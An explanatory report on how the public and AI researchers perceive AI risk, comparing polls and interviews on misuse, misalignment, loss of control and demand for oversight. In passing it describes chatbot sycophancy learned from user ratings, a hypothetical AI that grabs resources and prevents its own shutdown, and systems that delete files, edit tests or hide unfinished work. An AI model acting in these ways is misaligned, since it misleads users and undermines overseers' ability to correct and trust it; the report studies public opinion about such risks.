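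Many people may not separate misuse from loss of control. Independent Center's *What Does Main Street Really Think About AI?* (2026) describes interviews with 15 politically independent Americans, two of whom wanted AI substantially restricted or shut down. One of those two, Rochel, aged 21, feared that "we will no longer be able to control it", and then explained that elites would be running AI and that it might become smarter than people. In her account, ordinary people lose control to a powerful few, who may then lose it to AI. Asking her to choose between misuse and misalignment would miss how she connects them.

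For *Reflection of Its Creators*, Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups compared AI's traits with human ones, and also discussed AI as a product that people make and use. Assigning each interviewee a single metaphor would therefore leave out part of what they said.

### Failures that begin in training

Hardly anyone in these studies describes a system that learned the wrong thing from its training. A software engineer in Anthropic's study warned against building superintelligence "without solving alignment", but did not say how a system might become misaligned. In spring 2026, 1,087 American adults recorded spoken answers for Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), and a few said that even the people who build AI do not seem to control it. Those remarks come close to describing such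 a system, because they contradict the idea that AI does only what its makers program it to do.

Many people may not know enough about training to describe a failure caused by it. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults, in which 86% correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Respondents had a considerably worse understanding of how AI learns. Someone who does not know how developers train AI has little reason to wonder what else the training might reward.

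People do notice some of the results, though. In Anthropic's study, 10.8% complained about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users when it should disagree. One American said Claude had reinforced a mistaken view of family problems and should have been more critical. Training is a likely cause, because developers train chatbots on people's ratings of answers, and people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. A chatbot can therefore learn to please its users instead of helping them. Sycophancy of this kind is misalignment by the usual definition, and more people in the study raised it than raised existential risk.

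These users described what the chatbot did but didn't say why they thought it did so. An interviewer could ask whether they blame a company that wants to keep its customers, a chatbot that likes to flatter, or the ratings that rewarded it for agreeing.

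## Polls on misuse, loss of control and oversight

Pollsters ask everyone the same questions, so they can measure how common each worry is. But people can choose only from the failures on the pollster's list, whereas interviewers can learn which worries come to mind.

### Which dangers worry people most

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, had 403 Americans rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The three highest-rated concerns were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, according to Travis M. in *Study Report*. These are largely concerns about misuse, since most of the harm comes from people who want to deceive, rob or control others. A reader's comment on *What concerns people about AI*, a post introducing the study, lists average scores for many of the concerns.

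| Concern | Rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, including deepfakes | 1 | 3.20 |
| Scams and manipulation | 2 | 3.11 |
| Authoritarian control | 3 | 3.05 |
| Job losses | 4 | 2.80 |
| Concentration of power | 5 | 2.74 |
| Ceding control to AI | 7 | Between 2.5 and 2.7 |
| Superintelligence | 13 | Between 2.24 and 2.7 |
| Low-quality AI content | 14 | 2.24 |

The comment has no score for superintelligence, so the range in the table comes from the scores of the concerns ranked just above and below it. The whole range is above 2, which meant "somewhat concerned".

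Neither of the two concerns about control closely matches what AI researchers usually mean by loss of control. "Ceding control" meant that AI gradually takes over more decisions, as it already does when it chooses which videos people see next, and this can happen without any system escaping or resisting anyone. The short definition of superintelligence mentioned an AI with the power to shape civilisation, but called this a "hypothetical scenario". That phrase, which appears in none of the other 15 definitions, may have made the danger seem remote.

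About half of the participants, chosen at random, also read a longer description of each concern. The one for superintelligence explained misalignment quite well. In its example, an inventor tells an AI to make as much money as possible, so the AI might take over the planet's resources and prevent anyone from stopping it. Comparing the two groups' scores for this concern would show whether the explanation made people more worried, but Travis M. reports only the average across all 16 concerns. That average was 0.14 points higher with the longer descriptions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

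The study is too small to support Travis M.'s conclusion that more detail does not meaningfully increase concern. The published distribution of scores implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so the increase is an effect size (d) of roughly 0.15, slightly above the average for political metaphors. With about 200 people per group, the study would detect an effect that small only about one time in three.

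People who worried about one danger also tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, and Travis M. found that a single general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers. The two figures agree. If every pair of concerns had the same correlation, then:

share explained by one general factor = (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16 = 0.51

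All the correlations in the study were positive, which limits how distinct people's pictures of failure can be. If people who think of AI as a tool feared scammers but not superintelligence, and the reverse were true of people who think of it as an agent, the two worries would be negatively correlated.

Distinct pictures of AI could still explain some of the other half of the variation, although part of that half is random noise. The general factor may also partly reflect habit, because some people rate everything highly. Researchers could check by subtracting each person's average from their 16 ratings, leaving only what that person fears more or less than their own average.

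Clearer Thinking's poll shows slight signs of such differences. People who described themselves as more spiritual were more worried about autonomous weapons, relationships with AI, superintelligence and AI suffering, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.25. In all four, AI acts by itself or seems to have feelings, so perhaps spiritual people more readily think of it as a being, though Clearer Thinking did not ask them whether they do.

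### Job losses ahead of misuse, rogue AI last

Misuse ranked below other concerns in a much larger survey. For the first Anthropic Public Record, Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over in November and December 2025. From a list of 20 possible harms, people chose those that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job losses came first at 64%, followed by "cognitive dependency" (people losing the ability to think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52%. The first two could happen even with well-meaning users and a system that does exactly what its makers intended.

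More people worried about misuse, such as criminal use, surveillance and terrorism, than about misaligned AI "going rogue". The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking* puts worry about a rogue AI destroying civilisation at 27%, the lowest of the 20 figures. But that is only the most extreme result of misalignment, and someone who dismisses it might still worry about an AI system that deletes a colleague's files to free up space.

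"Misinformation" can also refer to different failures. Clearer Thinking defined it mainly as propaganda and deepfakes, which are misuse. Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) asked about misinformation in AI output, which could also include a chatbot's mistakes, a form of malfunction. In that poll of 1,519 people, 86% were at least somewhat concerned about it. Anthropic also counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", but got 52%. The gap may be partly because Anthropic had people flag their concerns before rating them, and because the surveys took place months apart. The order of concerns within one poll is therefore more informative than comparing percentages between polls.

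### Wanting control without fearing its loss

Far more people want the government to keep AI under control than say they worry about a rogue AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults conducted in late September 2026 by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans.

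These answers are compatible with Anthropic's 27%. People can want a safeguard without expecting to need it, as with fire exits in a theatre, and agreeing that control is important requires nothing of them. "Human control" is also a broad phrase, which may mean an off switch to one person and a human deciding who gets a mortgage to another. Opinion may also have changed between the two surveys, but their questions were too different to show whether it did.

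In an earlier poll by Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 26% disagreed. People can agree with that statement without thinking extinction is likely or feeling worried about it.

One person can also have several pictures of AI at once. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about the AP-NORC poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern is losing work to self-driving trucks. Theusch then brings up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and says that people relate to it. If a poll recorded only Theusch's main concern, its results would include job loss but not the *Terminator* image.

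### How much oversight people want

Most Americans favour more government oversight of AI, however pollsters word the question. The evidence includes surveys by Anthropic and AP-NORC, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, and a poll by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). The table quotes key phrases from the Annenberg and Pew questions and uses the pollsters' summaries for the others.

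| Pollster | Date | What people had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | November–December 2025 | Whether the government should be involved in the development and regulation of AI | 71% yes |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | How much confidence they have in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively" | 67% "not too much" or none |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | Whether government action so far to regulate AI is "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
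| Rutgers | July–August 2026 | Whether to regulate AI strictly because of its potential risks, or minimally to promote innovation | 59% strictly, 25% minimally |
| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | September 2026 | How important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Navigator Research | Published October 2026 | Whether they want more or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less |

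Support for strict regulation was lowest in the Rutgers survey, perhaps because its question mentioned a benefit of leaving AI alone. But Rutgers also recruited participants differently, from an online panel that was not a random sample, so the wording may not be the reason.

Majorities in both parties support government oversight of AI, though the gap between the parties varies by poll. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, while in the Annenberg poll, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Navigator Research found that the share wanting more regulation had risen by six points since December 2025. The Annenberg figure rose by 2.5 points between spring and summer 2026, which could be due to chance.

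Many people who want regulation must also doubt that the government can provide it. Pew Research Center found that 67% had low confidence in the government to regulate AI, up from 62% in 2024. Its *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that about six in ten lacked confidence in companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". In Anthropic's survey, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, compared with 20% for the federal government and 15% for AI companies. Navigator Research likewise found that people most trusted independent experts to regulate AI.

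When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices and 44% chose putting safety before growth. Independent watchdogs with real power (29%) and slower development to improve safety (27%) came next. Anthropic has a stake in the answers because it sells AI and has proposed its own rules for the industry. The answers don't show what people expect to go wrong, since a court could hold a company liable whether its system made a mistake, helped a criminal or pursued the wrong goal.

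Demand for oversight also does not closely follow worry. About 6% of Americans in Anthropic's survey used AI every day both at work and at home. These daily users worried less than the general public about all 20 harms, but 74% of them wanted the government involved, compared with 71% overall. The experiments with the fictional assistant Corion suggested that a text can increase fear without clearly increasing support for bans.

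Even a poll question about a specific safeguard may not show which failure people want it to prevent. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked about having government experts test the most advanced models before release. AIPI (2026) described the tests as checking whether a model could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and other dangerous uses, all of which are forms of misuse. The answers don't show whether supporters also want the experts to check if a model disobeys its developers. Pollsters could find out by describing the same tests to two random groups, giving misuse as the reason to one group and misalignment to the other.

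### AI that assists and AI that decides

The Rutgers survey comes closest to a question about tools and agents. In July 2026, researchers asked 5,154 American adults what role AI should have in decisions about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision in any of these cases. Many more would let it assist (34% for hiring and 26% for parole, for example). Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, did not want AI involved at all.

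For hiring, the gap between AI assisting and AI deciding alone is at least 24 percentage points. Most experiments that change only the words used for an AI system have found much smaller effects, or none. But the Rutgers researchers described two different uses of AI, rather than describing the same use with two metaphors. Their results show that people object to AI having the final say, whether or not they would call such a system an agent.

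People may also object for reasons unrelated to misalignment. A parole applicant might want a human to hear the case even if the software were perfectly accurate. Others may expect mistakes or discrimination, or want someone they can appeal to. About three-quarters of participants wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to evaluate people. Disclosure would help with an appeal but would not stop a system from pursuing the wrong goal.

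Human supervision can also fail through overreliance. If a manager approves every rejection the software recommends, the AI is effectively making the decisions, even though its official role is to assist. The survey did not cover that arrangement.

### What AI researchers worry about

The public worries more about misuse than misalignment, and AI researchers, who know far more about AI, have similar priorities, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the public's view. In the Rutgers survey, people judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average, while daily users got 49%.

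*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, run in June and July 2024, of 4,260 people who had published AI research. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, assigning each answer up to three.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
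| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Errors and other limits on performance | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Overuse | 3.3% |
| Uncritical use | 3.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3% of researchers put existential risk first, but that figure understates concern about misalignment, which has a separate category. "Alignment and control" and "existential risk" together account for up to 7.4% of answers, and a few more such concerns may be among the answers about superintelligence or unspecified safety problems. Their term "misuse" covers careless as well as harmful use, so only "malicious use" matches misuse by a person with a bad purpose. With these adjustments, malicious use still leads, but by about 10.6% to 7.4% rather than by three to one.

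Researchers and the British public also picked the same three negative effects most often when given the same list: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about benefits. In the researchers' survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% in a 2023 survey of the British public.

The comparison is limited because only about 5% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues contacted completed the survey, most respondents were academics, and they answered before AI agents were in wide use. It also does not rule out an effect of metaphor, because researchers use metaphors too. One researcher, answering about misuse, called AI "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands". Another had no worries, because "it's just a software".

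### Other explanations for the focus on misuse

The tool metaphor would lead people to worry more about misuse than about misalignment, but so would several other things, including direct experience. Most people have come across a fake picture or a suspicious phone call, while few have noticed an AI system working against their instructions.

However, people's fears do not closely follow their own experience. In Clearer Thinking's study, 43% were more worried about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while 2.4% were more worried about their own lives. Anthropic found that about a fifth of people who feared dependence on AI would feel significant disruption if it disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of people without that fear. In the Annenberg poll, heavy users and people who had not used AI in the past month were about equally likely to expect harm to privacy (69%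 and 68%) and to jobs (57% and 58%). This comparison only partly tests the effect of experience, since people who never use a chatbot can still get scam calls that use a cloned voice.

O'Donovan and colleagues write that the media emphasize existential risk, which should make people more worried about losing control, not less. But they did not measure coverage, and journalists also report on misuse such as deepfakes and fraud.

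Trends in general concern do not answer the question either. Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% the following summer, while news coverage and use of AI both grew. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since, including June 2026, even though AI agents have spread.

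Question wording probably explains part of the pattern. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that poll results depend heavily on how pollsters frame questions, whom they sample and when. A rogue AI that destroys civilisation is an extreme example of misalignment, while "scams" includes ordinary misuse. None of Clearer Thinking's 16 concerns resembles a system that edits its tests or hides unfinished work. When Pew Research Center let people give their reasons in their own words, they mentioned doubts about controlling AI more often than crime and other malicious uses.

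But the make-up of the list does not fully explain Clearer Thinking's result. At most about six of the 16 concerns were mainly misuse. If people had ranked the list at random, misuse would have taken all three top places only about one time in 28:

(6 ÷ 16) × (5 ÷ 15) × (4 ÷ 14) ≈ 0.036

People may also be right about which harms are likelier. Criminals already use AI for fraud, and no AI has destroyed civilisation. Someone who worries in proportion to likelihood will rank fraud higher, whether they think of AI as a hammer or a person. Hoes and Gilardi's participants did rate immediate harms as likelier than existential ones. Passing off AI work as one's own and flooding the internet with low-quality content both involve a human culprit, but people ranked them 12th and 14th, below ceding control to AI. The tool metaphor doesn't explain this ranking, but good judgement does, since people seem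 to care about how much harm an action does and not just whether a person is behind it.

This explanation probably accounts for much of catastrophe's low ranking. It works less well for everyday misalignment, which AI companies and outside testers now find regularly. People who judged that risk accurately might worry about it quite a lot, but polls can show that worry only if respondents know about the risk and have a chance to mention it.

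None of these polls can separate the effect of metaphor from other explanations, because none of them records which metaphor each person holds. Suppose that half the public thinks of AI as a tool and half as an agent, and that 60% of everyone worries most about misuse. Those figures don't show whether people who think of AI as a tool are more likely to worry most about misuse.

| Share who worry most about misuse | If metaphor makes no difference | If metaphor makes a large difference |
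|---|---|---|
| People who think of AI as a tool | 60% | 80% |
| People who think of AI as an agent | 60% | 40% |
| Everyone | 60% | 60% |

A pollster who sees only the bottom row cannot tell the two cases apart. Adding Cheng and colleagues' question about metaphors would reveal the other rows, but would not prove that the metaphor caused the worry. A person who has lost money to a scammer might call AI a tool and fear misuse because of that experience.

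O'Donovan and colleagues come closest to connecting a belief about what AI is with the failures people expect. Among researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. But the first group was also more likely to name privacy (5% compared with 2%), which has no obvious connection with that belief. The two groups may therefore differ in other ways that affect what they worry about.
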